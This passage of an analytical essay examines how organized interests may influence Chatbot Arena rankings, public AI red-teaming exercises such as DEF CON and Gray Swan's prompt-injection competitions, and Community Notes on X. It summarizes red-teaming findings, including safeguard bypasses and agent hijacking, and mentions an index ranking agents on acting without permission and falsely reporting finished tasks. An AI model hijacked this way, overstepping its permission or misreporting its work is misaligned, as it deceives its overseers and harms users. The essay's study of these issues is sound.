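Singh and colleagues also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. A retired model's score can become outdated as the questions change. The share of non-English questions, for example, rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through such a shift changed the ranking of the other three.

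### The operators' reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised some improvements but disputed most of the findings. Its strongest objection was to the simulated gain, which depended on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary. LMArena put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to zero as people voted on the released model.

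A model with an 11-point lead beats the lower-rated model about 51.6% of the time, a difference hardly any user would notice. The lead can still affect a ranking in which four models score between 1052 and 1069.

LMArena also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so they did not show a real difference in quality. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because the advantage comes from keeping the luckier of two equally good entries.

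Chatbot Arena's operators think it is good to help a developer find its best version when the versions really differ. The Llama 4 release showed a problem with this view. Meta's entry in the ranking was a version customized to appeal to voters, and the operators had to add the publicly downloadable version separately. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, they complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" what it had entered.

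LMArena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had capacity for. Since January 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, including vision models, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI. This counts against the idea that only a few favoured developers could test privately, at least by 2025. But Cohere's researchers say they had tested nothing privately before their experiments, and that they learned of the practice only when they asked the operators about something else.

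The operators also denied having an "unstated policy", pointing out that LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, had published its rules in March 2024 (LMSYS, 2024). Yet they promised to state that every developer may test multiple versions, which suggests that the old rules had not made this clear.

Two other disagreements are smaller than they look. LMArena said open models made up 40.9% of the ranking's data, not the 8.8% it attributed to the critics. But the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the open-weight models in Singh and colleagues' data brings the total to 38.6%. LMArena also objected that the 112% gain came from an AI judge, not human voters. It was right that this does not measure the gain on the live site, although Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the site's own ranking.

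Finally, LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is sensible for a free chatbot service, but it gives the leading developers more data they can use to stay ahead.

### What changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of 30 April 2026, adopts one in full.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
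|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Developers receive private results and can withdraw a version |
| Limit the number of private versions | No fixed limit, only what the system can handle |
| Retire open and proprietary models in equal proportions | No such rule |
| Give more comparisons to models whose scores are still uncertain | Usually equal chances, with adjustments such as more exposure for new and leading models |
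| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Since September 2025, Arena has also marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. Developers that offer early public access to a model must confirm in writing that it is identical to the version they will release. These rules deal well with lucky scores and with a repeat of the Llama 4 episode. They do less about unequal access to data, because Arena still gives developers conversations from private tests. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a newer version of the policy, keeps private testing and the right to withdraw.

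### Selling tests to the companies it ranks

Companies whose models Chatbot Arena ranked helped to fund it while it was still a university project. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang and colleagues (2024) thank Google, Microsoft, IBM and the investment firm a16z for their support. In spring 2025 the project became a company, and LMArena promised that it would "always be a neutral, open, community-driven space". Chowdhry (2025) reported in *LMArena* that the company raised $100 million that May from a16z, the University of California's investment arm and others.

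In September 2025 the company began selling a service called AI Evaluations to AI labs and other businesses. Felicis, one of its investors, says the leading model developers use the service. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), annualized revenue was $30 million when Arena announced a $150 million funding round in January 2026, and had passed $100 million by October. The October funding round valued the company at $3.1 billion. By June 2026 the site had more than 10 million monthly users, and users had cast a total of over 82 million votes.

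Arena says the industry needs a neutral third party to measure how models perform for real users, as 杨 (2026) reports in *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资*. But its customers include the companies it is supposed to judge neutrally. Sacra, an investment research firm, says customers pay according to the number of comparisons, votes and questions they use, so Arena earns more when developers test more.

If those sales include tests of unreleased models, strictly limiting private versions would cost Arena money, and requiring publication might drive customers away. Arena's leaderboard policy does not mention payment. Private testing began before the paid service, so the service can't have caused it, but selling the service may give Arena a reason not to restrict private testing.

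As with Ruby Central's sponsors, a large customer could influence Arena without demanding anything. Arena is better protected in one respect, because its customers are rivals and would object if it openly favoured one of them. Their rivalry protects it less when they want the same thing, such as the right to keep poor results private.

The conflict of interest now extends beyond rankings of which chatbot people prefer. In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents on failures such as acting without permission and falsely reporting that a task is finished. The index uses real working sessions rather than votes, so Arena's definitions of failure matter more. A developer that sells agents to businesses has good reason to care how Arena defines those failures.

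### False voters or privileged access

On this evidence, privileged access is a bigger problem than false votes. Developers have used private testing on a large scale, and Arena's rules still permit it. Filters for suspicious voters can't correct for this, because every vote in a private test may be honest. The evidence for false votes comes from simulations, and the operators have since made such votes harder to cast.

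This judgement could change if someone uncovered a real voting campaign, and one could have gone unnoticed because a careful campaign would look like ordinary use. The two problems may also overlap. Huang and colleagues think a model's own developer could most easily cast false votes for it. The size of the advantage from private testing remains uncertain, and the best estimate of how much of it is due to luck comes from the company that runs the tests.

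None of this amounts to capture by a single developer. The leading companies compete for first place, and Arena can change its rules without their consent. The voters have no formal say in those rules, although their unpaid work produces the ranking. Arena could publish, next to each model's score, how many versions its developer tested and how those versions did. Voters and other readers could then judge the advantage for themselves.

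## Public red-teaming of AI models

People who join a public red-teaming exercise try to make a model break its rules, so that the developer can fix the faults they find and outsiders can learn how far to trust the model. Unlike Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, these exercises usually involve no vote. An organized interest that wanted a flattering result would therefore have to influence the choice of testers, the tasks, the grading or the report.

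A nonprofit or a security company usually runs the exercise and writes the tasks, often with a government agency and the developers of the models being tested. Organizers usually need the developers' cooperation because most leading models run only on the developers' servers. Each task describes a failure for participants to elicit, such as a false account of a law. Participants pick a task, talk to a model on a website, and submit the conversation when they think they have succeeded. Graders then accept or reject it. The highest scorers win prizes, and the organizer and its partners decide what to publish.

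### DEF CON, August 2023

The first large exercise of this kind took place at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes tests of AI systems, ran it. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the models' developers were Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, built the testing platform. The White House supported the event, and *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) called it the first public one of its kind. The organizers matched each task to a principle in the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights".

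The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants, 21 tasks and 17,469 conversations in two and a half days. The tasks ranged from getting a model to make arithmetic errors to getting it to claim that some groups of people are worth less than others. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations and graders accepted 2,702, or 42.3%. The slides give 45.39%, which would be correct if about 430 submissions were never graded. The top three scorers each won a $4,500 graphics card from NVIDIA, one of the eight developers.

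Because participants chose their own tasks, some subjects got far more attention than others. The most popular task, which involved a hidden credit card number, drew 2,350 conversations. False information about citizens' rights drew 275, and inconsistent treatment of minority and majority groups drew 191. The total of 17,469 conversations is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly participants tested a particular kind of failure.

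Fortune (2023) reported during the event that the findings would not be public until about the following February. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the report's summary. The report found that ordinary users could get biased or false answers without meaning to. When users were aggressive, the models mostly matched their aggression and in a few cases calmed the exchange, but did not radicalize the users further.

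The dataset omitted the developers' names, so readers could not learn which of the eight models had done worst. Caution about rankings was reasonable, because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training while others had supplied systems with extra layers of protection, and a ranking would have penalized the first group for their choice of model. But omitting the names also spared all eight companies embarrassment.

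Two of those companies, Cohere and Google, had employees among the report's authors, and all the partners could review the report before publication. The report describes its analysis as independent, and there is no evidence that a company changed a finding. Advance review can catch mistakes, but it also gives companies a chance to soften findings. Publishing the partners' comments would let readers see which had happened.

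### A report that NIST did not release

In autumn 2024 Humane Intelligence worked on two linked exercises with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes both from the organizers' side. Any adult living in the United States could join the first, which was online, and 457 people enrolled. The organizers chose red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers for the second, which took place in October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security. Developers applied to enter their products, and four took part.

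The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarizes a 2025 WIRED investigation that made NIST's part in the second exercise widely known. About 40 researchers spent two days testing Meta's Llama model and products from Anote, Synthesia and Robust Intelligence. They found 139 ways around the systems' safeguards and reported that some categories in NIST's risk framework were too vague to use. The organizers finished a report, but NIST did not release it.

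Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity. NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment.

The evidence that the report went unreleased is much stronger than the evidence about why. Kennedy and colleagues, writing a year after the exercise, still called the government partner "undisclosed" and described the design without listing the findings. The claim of a political motive rests on anonymous sources. If those sources are right, officials guessed what the new administration would dislike, much as Ruby Central's directors may have guessed what a sponsor wanted.

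NIST (2025) did publish a report, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, on the wider pilot that included the online exercise. It covers seven applications from five organizations. The tasks were revealing television plots, breaking dietary restrictions and inventing travel information. NIST deliberately chose these mild tasks as stand-ins for more serious failures. Plot spoilers, for instance, represented private or dangerous information. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning similar evaluations.

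So the agency had not abandoned red-teaming, and the unreleased report was more likely held back because of its subject. Or NIST may not have wanted to embarrass companies. The sample results in the published report refer to "Application A", "B" and "C", whereas journalists could name the products at CAMLIS.

Singapore's government handled publication differently after its 2026 exercise. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) gave early results and promised a detailed report later that year. A public promise makes a missing report easy to notice, though it doesn't force an agency to publish.

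### Competitions that developers help pay for

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs regular public red-teaming competitions. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 since September 2024, with 147 models and more than $1 million in prizes. One that began in late 2025 tested whether outsiders could hijack AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, for a prize pool of $40,000.

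Britain's AI Security Institute and several leading developers sponsored the competition. Gray Swan designed the 41 scenarios with the institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Seventeen of the paper's 31 authors worked for Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic, and all three companies had models in the competition.

Some of the rules limited what a biased participant could do. The website hid the models' names and gave each participant a different set of aliases, which made it hard for participants to spare one company's model or concentrate on a rival's. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, software checked whether the agent had carried out the forbidden action, which reduced the opportunity for favouritism in grading. The paper also gives results for each model by name, unlike the DEF CON report.

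The disclosure rules depend on who is asking:

| Recipient | What it gets |
|---|---|
| Partner developers | All data on their own models and on open-weight models |
| The British institute and its US counterpart, CAISI | All data |
| The public | Results by model, the testing software and 95 attacks on one open model |

The 95 attacks are about 1% of the successful ones. Publishing attacks that still work would help criminals, so it is reasonable to keep most of them private. The two government institutes can check the company's analysis against the full data. CAISI also helped design the analysis, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. But CAISI is part of NIST, and the unreleased report shows that giving an agency the findings doesn't guarantee that the public will see them.

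A larger competition in October and November 2026 offered $300,000. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, lists the sponsors as Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Reflection entered its model, Beam, and said it was sponsoring the event to improve future models and safeguards (*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)). Developers have good reason to pay people to find faults in their models before criminals do. As with Arena's customers, rivalry among the sponsors makes favouritism less likely, but would not stop them from keeping a subject that embarrassed them all out of the contest.

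### Who sets the limits

Developers help write the tasks, as Gray Swan's competition shows, but there is no documented case of one getting a task removed. A government can also narrow the tasks. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for removing terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change" from NIST's risk framework, The Decoder reports. The organizers at CAMLIS had based their tasks on that framework. Future organizers who did the same could lose whole subjects without anyone interfering in their exercise, though this is an inference from the plan and has not been shown to happen.

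A company can also limit a test by choosing which version of its product to enter. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that every model on the public site has its safeguards switched on. That is sensible for a site open to strangers, and it means testers examine what customers use, but testers cannot learn how a model would behave if its safeguards failed.

Outside testers also depend on developers for access and legal protection. *To Err is AI* (2024), a paper about the 2024 DEF CON exercise, argues that missing disclosure channels and protections for researchers have "stifled much-needed evaluations". The 2024 event was meant to be closer to a realistic evaluation than the 2023 one, and CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes it as "less flashy and more procedural". The problem has continued since then. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad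 (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will produce meaningful oversight.

None of these accounts documents a company cutting off a tester over an unwelcome finding, but a tester who needs a company's permission again next year has a reason to avoid offending it. The same may be true of Gray Swan's best participants, because Gray Swan can invite them to do paid work, although nobody has shown that this affects what they report.

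An evaluator can at least tell readers how much it depends on the industry. The nonprofit Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* rules out funding that gives a donor editorial control, and requires disclosure when a developer has paid for an evaluation. Transluce says that 32% of its 2025 revenue was unrestricted donations from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees, and another 6% was unrestricted donations from that of OpenAI employees. Readers may find the combined 38% worrying, but the disclosure lets them take it into account.

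### Too many reports to read

The best evidence on flooding comes from ordinary software. In April 2019 curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, started a bug bounty, which paid people who reported security flaws. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026 (*The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026)). Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, said that AI-written and other bad reports had kept increasing and that the project had to slow the flood "in order not to drown" (etn.se, *cURL removes bug bounties*). Most of the AI-written reports were nonsense, but maintainers needed time to find that out.

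TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's conclusion that bounties give people "too strong incentives" to invent problems. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, so the project would have missed real fixes if it had rejected everything written with AI. Curl also tried moving reports to GitHub, decided that this was a mistake, and returned to its previous platform in March, still without paying for reports (*curl security moves again* (2026)).

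These people apparently wanted money, and nobody has shown that an organized interest directed them. There is no documented case of deliberate flooding in AI red-teaming either, but it would probably take little effort. If each of the 6,384 submissions at DEF CON had taken five minutes to grade, grading would have taken 532 hours. A company that expected bad results could double that time with worthless entries and delay the findings until its next model was out.

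Gray Swan's competitions are already too large for people to read every attempt. Gray Swan announced judges from the British and American institutes for a spring 2025 competition (*UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*), and participants made 1.8 million attempts (Gray Swan, 2025). Software can judge that many attempts when the failure is a plain fact, such as whether an agent sent a payment, but it is less reliable where people disagree about what counts as a failure. Even on NIST's tame tasks, annotators recorded 185 violations, 445 non-violations and 111 cases they could not decide.

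Dropping the rewards would probably work less well for a competition, because prizes attract many of its participants. Deducting points for rejected submissions might be better. The winner at DEF CON had 21 of 24 submissions accepted and would have lost little, while someone submitting junk for a prize would fall behind. Deductions would not stop a saboteur who doesn't care about points, so organizers would also need to limit submissions per person.

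### Open events and confidential networks

Gray Swan also runs private competitions for developers, in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and may work on models without safeguards. Confidentiality lets a company show outsiders a model that would be dangerous to release, and lets it fix flaws before others learn of them. The skill required is another reason to invite testers. Fredrikson told Kahn that testing agents takes more technical expertise than the early chatbot contests did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

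The early contests also showed that an invitation list can miss useful testers. The best performer on Gray Swan's original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. Kennedy and colleagues argue that in-house teams are often too uniform and tend to prefer their own company's definitions of harm to ones users might give. In late 2024, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's government ran an exercise across nine countries and languages, partly to find problems that depend on local culture.

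The results of public events are also harder to suppress. People outside NIST knew that the CAMLIS exercise had taken place, so they could ask what had happened to its report. The public might never learn that a private exercise had produced one. An organizer could keep the working attacks confidential and still announce each private exercise in advance, listing its sponsors and tasks and setting a date for publishing at least the number of failures found.

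## Community Notes on X

In public red-teaming, the organizers make the final decision on what counts as a failure, but on X, volunteers decide which corrections everyone sees. The larger political side could therefore outvote the smaller one. Community Notes tries to prevent this through bridging, which counts support for a note only to the extent that it comes from people who usually disagree with each other. Meta uses the same core formula, and TikTok and Google have similar systems.

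### From proposal to public note

People need an account with a verified phone number to rate notes (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, *Gaming Consensus*, 2026). They earn the right to write notes by rating other people's, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading proposes a note, usually a sentence or two with links to sources. Other contributors then rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

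X's software combines the ratings and gives the note a status. A "Helpful" note appears under the post for everybody. Only contributors see notes with the status "Not Helpful" or "Needs More Ratings". A note effectively needs ten ratings to become Helpful, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the engineers who run the programme. The software repeats the calculation as ratings come in, so a note can appear and then vanish. X locks the status after two weeks.

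*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, since updated) reports that about 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note by June 2026. About 605,000 take part in a typical month, but only about 40,000 of them write notes. Of the notes written since the start of 2024, 9.4% are rated Helpful and 87.1% still need more ratings.

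Contributors choose which notes to rate rather than being assigned them at random. X publishes the Community Notes code and, after 48 hours, all the ratings, so anyone with enough computing power can rerun the calculation.

### Why one-sided support is not enough

The software turns each rating into a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then tries to predict every rating with this formula:

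predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The average tendency of all raters to call notes helpful |
| i_u | How much more or less generous rater u is than the average |
| i_n | The helpfulness score of note n, after allowing for the other terms |
| f_u | The viewpoint of rater u, a positive or negative number |
| f_n | The viewpoint of note n, on the same scale |

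If the rater and the note have viewpoints with the same sign, f_u·f_n is positive, and the formula predicts a better rating. The software estimates viewpoints from which people rate the same notes alike, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. The resulting scale usually matches political orientation.

The software finds the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for the helpfulness score and 0.03 for viewpoints. Because the weight on helpfulness is five times as large, the software attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where possible. A note needs a helpfulness score above 0.40 to be shown.

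Suppose, for example, that μ is 0.2, that every rater is of average generosity (i_u = 0), and that each has a viewpoint of either +0.5 or −0.5. Ten raters, all at +0.5, call a note helpful. The best fit is a helpfulness score of 0.33 and a note viewpoint of 0.83, which predicts a rating of about 0.95 (0.2 + 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.83). A helpfulness score of 0.75 with a viewpoint of zero would predict the same rating, but it is a worse fit because its penalty, 0.15 × i_n² + 0.03 × f_n², is about 0.08 instead of 0.04. The note therefore scores 0.33 and stays hidden. In this simplified version, it would stay hidden even with a thousand more supporters at +0.5.

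If five of the ten supporters are at −0.5 instead, a shared viewpoint can't explain why all ten approve, because any note viewpoint that raised the predicted ratings for one group would lower them for the other. The software therefore has to attribute the approval to the note's helpfulness.

| Ratings | Helpfulness score (i_n) | Note viewpoint (f_n) | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from one side, all helpful | 0.33 | 0.83 | No |
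| Five from each side, all helpful | 0.70 | 0 | Yes |
| Five helpful from one side, five not helpful from the other | 0.26 | 0.89 | No |

The two hidden notes would also fail a second condition. A note's viewpoint score must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

### Campaigns to hide notes

Hiding a note is easier than getting one shown, because a note needs support from raters on both sides and is hidden if they stop agreeing. The coordination journalists have documented was aimed at hiding notes.

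The news site Indicator found five accounts that had worked together during the 2024 British election to remove corrections from posts by the Conservative Party, its candidates and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. They rated down 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts and often wrote their own notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election. An unusually high share of the notes on the 84 posts lost their Helpful status.

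Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and neither the Conservative Party nor X answered its questions. It also found that the group's objections were sometimes right and some of the group's attempts failed. Five people who belong to the same party and chat group could have done this without instruction from the party. The coordination was hidden, but it fell well short of capture, since it affected 84 posts and gave nobody control over the programme.

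Other campaigns are run openly. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes how the owner of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers asked them to rate down a note on one of the owner's X posts. The note had gained Helpful status about three hours after the post went up, and it lost that status about a day later. The reporters found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and one other. On Wikipedia, such an appeal would break the rule against canvassing.

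A note's disappearance after an appeal is weak evidence that the appeal worked, because many notes disappear anyway. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and 30.2% later lost their Helpful status. Notes on political posts, health posts, and posts by verified accounts were more likely to disappear.

They also found that the number of ratings rose by 39.3% immediately after a note became visible. People whose past ratings resembled the note writer's became more supportive, and people with opposing records became more hostile. When the researchers recalculated the scores without these two groups' later ratings, the scores of notes that had disappeared rose substantially. They acknowledge that they cannot distinguish between personal bias, ordinary partisanship and coordination in the data.

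Simulations can separate the causes because researchers decide how each rater behaves. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on 20,000 simulated notes and 10,750 simulated raters, and found that 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted. Across the whole programme, that would be roughly 30,000 to 121,000 of the people active each month, a group that would be hard to organize in secret. But most notes attract few raters, so a much smaller group can be a large share of those who rate a particular note, and in Britain five accounts seem to have made a difference.

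Organized groups could also try to get bad notes shown. Using past data, Selvam and colleagues estimated that coordinated accounts could use fewer than ten ratings per note to lift up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold for being shown. The estimate covers only the core formula, not the safeguards X adds to it. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, and X introduced a new defence before they published.

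### How X checks the ratings

One of X's older safeguards looks for accounts whose ratings coincide more often than chance would explain. X can discard those ratings, or recalculate the scores without them to see which notes change a lot. Selvam and colleagues consider this the most direct defence against a group that uses the same accounts repeatedly, because each new target adds evidence of coordination. There would probably be little such evidence the first time a group acted.

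X also recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then scores too low must collect more ratings. This limits the influence of a few very active people, whether or not they coordinate. Another rule requires at least four helpful ratings, and sometimes more, from each side of the viewpoint scale. This blocks notes whose support comes openly from one camp, but adds little protection against a well-prepared group.

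Stricter identity checks would exclude some honest volunteers, as they would in open-source software, and a higher threshold would delay good notes as well as bad ones. X's new defence avoids most of these problems by distinguishing between two groups of raters. Some people rate a note because they came across it or went looking for it, and others because X asked them to, through a notification or a feed of notes that need help. X now calculates a second score from only the ratings it asked for. If this differs too much from the score based on all ratings, the note can't become Helpful.

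This works because an organized group can choose which notes to rate but not which notes X asks its accounts to rate. Suppose a group needs ten ratings. If every account can rate every note, ten accounts are enough. If X counts ratings only from a random 1% of contributors, it will on average ask one in 100 of the group's accounts, so the group needs about 1,000 accounts to get ten ratings counted. Selvam and colleagues estimate that keeping an account costs about $3 a month, mainly for the phone plan. The accounts would then cost about $3,000 a month instead of $30, and casting the ratings would add almost nothing in either case.

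The 1% is an illustration, and the paper does not state what share of contributors X actually asks. A political party could easily afford $3,000, and it could spread the cost by using the accounts on many notes, though this would produce more matching ratings for the search to detect. The sample is also not fully random, since people can ignore a request, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

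A bigger limitation is that the check, as Selvam and colleagues describe it, only stops notes from being shown. It does not restore notes that an organized group has pushed below the threshold, as the British accounts and the Telegram channels tried to do. The search for matching ratings could help restore them, because X can recalculate a hidden note's score without the suspicious accounts. X could also use the ratings it asked for to reconsider notes that score well among those raters but badly overall.

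Outsiders can test some of these defences because X publishes its data. Truong and colleagues used X's code because neither Meta nor TikTok gives access to its data or algorithm. A journalist would find it much harder to uncover a campaign like the British one on Meta's platforms or TikTok.

### Who writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has let people connect AI systems that propose notes. Miller and colleagues describe an entry test based on a system's 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95% of these notes must have working links, at least 98% must pass a check for abuse, and enough of them must address the post's claims without adding opinion. Of the 65 accounts that started the test, 32 published notes for rating and 19 were still active in June 2026.

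AI writers also have a daily limit that depends on their results. If an AI writer's Helpful notes outnumber its Not Helpful notes by 10% of its recent total, it can submit 50 notes a day, and at 20% it can submit 500. This protects raters from large numbers of poor notes better than a fixed limit would, and resembles the limits open-source projects put on AI contributors.

Raters have responded well to the AI notes. R Street analysed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of them. Among notes that received a verdict of Helpful or Not Helpful, raters found 88.8% of the AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of the human ones.

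That comparison leaves out most notes. Of all the notes in the study, only 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones became Helpful. Together the figures imply that about 80% of AI notes and 87% of human notes never received a verdict, either because too few people rated them or because their support was too one-sided. In 17.6% of their notes, human contributors argued that a post was not misleading. AI writers can't write such notes, and X does not display them. Excluding them would raise the human rate to about 10.8%, still well below the AI rate.

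AI writers can also improve their record by using software, described by Miller and colleagues, that monitors early ratings and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed, often before they can be found Not Helpful. Human writers can delete notes too, but few would check the ratings every minute. If AI writers were already deleting notes this way during R Street's study, the 88.8% figure may overstate their performance.

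AI accounts soon wrote a much larger share of the notes the public sees. Indicator reported that eight of them wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. It said power over the programme was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". R Street noted that X had not disclosed who ran the AI accounts.

In October it became clear that X itself ran the most important AI note writers. *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026), an item written with Indicator's editors, drew on the engineers' paper and the code they had released. It reported that six accounts using X's own software, the Community Writer, had produced more than 90% of AI notes in September and 55% of Helpful notes from any source.

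The two descriptions can be reconciled. Hobbyists and researchers run some AI writers, but only a small part of the total. Indicator interviewed three researchers who were testing them, and Miller and colleagues list academics and independent developers among the users. Nobody has publicly matched May's eight accounts to September's six, so some of the eight may have belonged to outsiders. But in June, X's software alone wrote 52% of Helpful notes. Unless that share had jumped since May, X was probably responsible for most of the eight accounts' notes that month.

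### Does X have an advantage?

Miller and colleagues say that the Community Writer takes the same entry test as everyone else, has the same limits, and gets its information through the same public connection. DiResta argues that X still has advantages in cost and scale. In June the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts to get about 3,600 Helpful notes, or one for every 66 drafts. An unpaid outsider would struggle to afford that many drafts. Outsiders also pay for X's Grok model or for searches of X's posts, while X's engineers get both free.

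Both descriptions can be true, since equal rules don't give everyone equal resources. But the engineers' paper also mentions a rule that favours X. X forbids outsiders to use its content to train or fine-tune foundation or frontier models, the general-purpose kind that includes Grok. The Community Writer uses a version of Grok that X trained further on Community Notes data to write notes that raters like. A competitor can copy the Community Writer's code but could not legally build an equivalent model from X's data.

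X's software also benefits from speed. When it and another AI writer both proposed a note that stayed up on the same post, X's note came first 95% of the time. X also gives priority to notes by successful writers, human or AI, when it notifies contributors about notes to rate. X writes most of the visible notes, sets the rules for writers and chooses whom to ask for ratings. This gives it a conflict of interest, as Arena has, though nobody has shown that X chose raters to help its own notes.

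### Is it still a crowd check?

Human ratings still decide which notes appear. X can't publish a note from its own software unless raters from both sides support it. Counting deleted notes, about 9% of the software's notes reach Helpful status, a rate DiResta describes as similar to that of other good AI writers and worse than that of some of the most prolific humans. Raters also see a label on AI-written notes.

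Raters can judge only the notes that somebody proposes. A note's writer chooses which post to correct, which errors to mention and which sources to cite. In June, 42% of the posts with a Helpful note had only AI-written notes, and 30% had only human-written ones. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI's note and saw no reason to write another. That may often be right, but it is also possible that nobody with relevant knowledge saw the post, or that a volunteer didn't write a better note because an adequate one was already there.

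Automated selection could also steer the programme away from contentious subjects. The Community Writer predicts which posts are likely to end up with a Helpful note and skips most of the others. In the largest group of candidate posts, it considered only 17.1%. A system that learns from past agreement will probably avoid subjects on which people seldom agree, and the daily limits encourage every AI writer to do the same. AI writers had not abandoned politics, however. R Street found that 15.8% of AI notes on politics became Helpful, compared with 5.7% of human ones, though the AI writers may have chosen the easier political posts.

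The engineers describe AI notes as an addition to human work. The total number of Helpful notes per day did rise by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, but the number written by humans seems to have fallen by at least 16%. If X's accounts wrote 55% of Helpful notes by the end of that period, everyone else wrote at most 45%, or about 84 notes for every 100 Helpful notes a year earlier. AI may not be the cause of the decline, since the share of notes that become Helpful had been falling since May 2024.

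The programme was also losing writers before AI arrived. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that 40% of people who wrote their first note in late 2023 were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in late 2024. To test whether publication encourages beginners to write again, they compared those whose first note scored just above the 0.40 publication threshold with those whose note fell just below it. Publication seemed to raise the chance of a second note by 9.6 percentage points, but the uncertainty range was −3.3 to +23.5, so there may be no effect.

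If raters left as well, the human check would weaken, because an organized group would make up a larger share of those who remained. X has reason to keep raters interested. The Community Writer's notes received 22% of all ratings but accounted for 52% of Helpful notes, so people who rate them are more likely to see their ratings help produce a Helpful note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. Grok drafts these notes and contributors revise them through ratings and suggestions, which gives volunteers some say over the wording.

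The crowd therefore still checks which notes X publishes, but it has much less control over which notes are proposed. X always owned Community Notes, so this is not capture from outside, but the programme was meant to take these decisions away from the company. In DiResta's words, X "has ended up reclaiming much of that power". Its use of that power is now easier to examine, because the released code lists the accounts involved and includes X's instructions to its models, though those instructions don't reveal everything a model has learned in training.

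### What consensus leaves out

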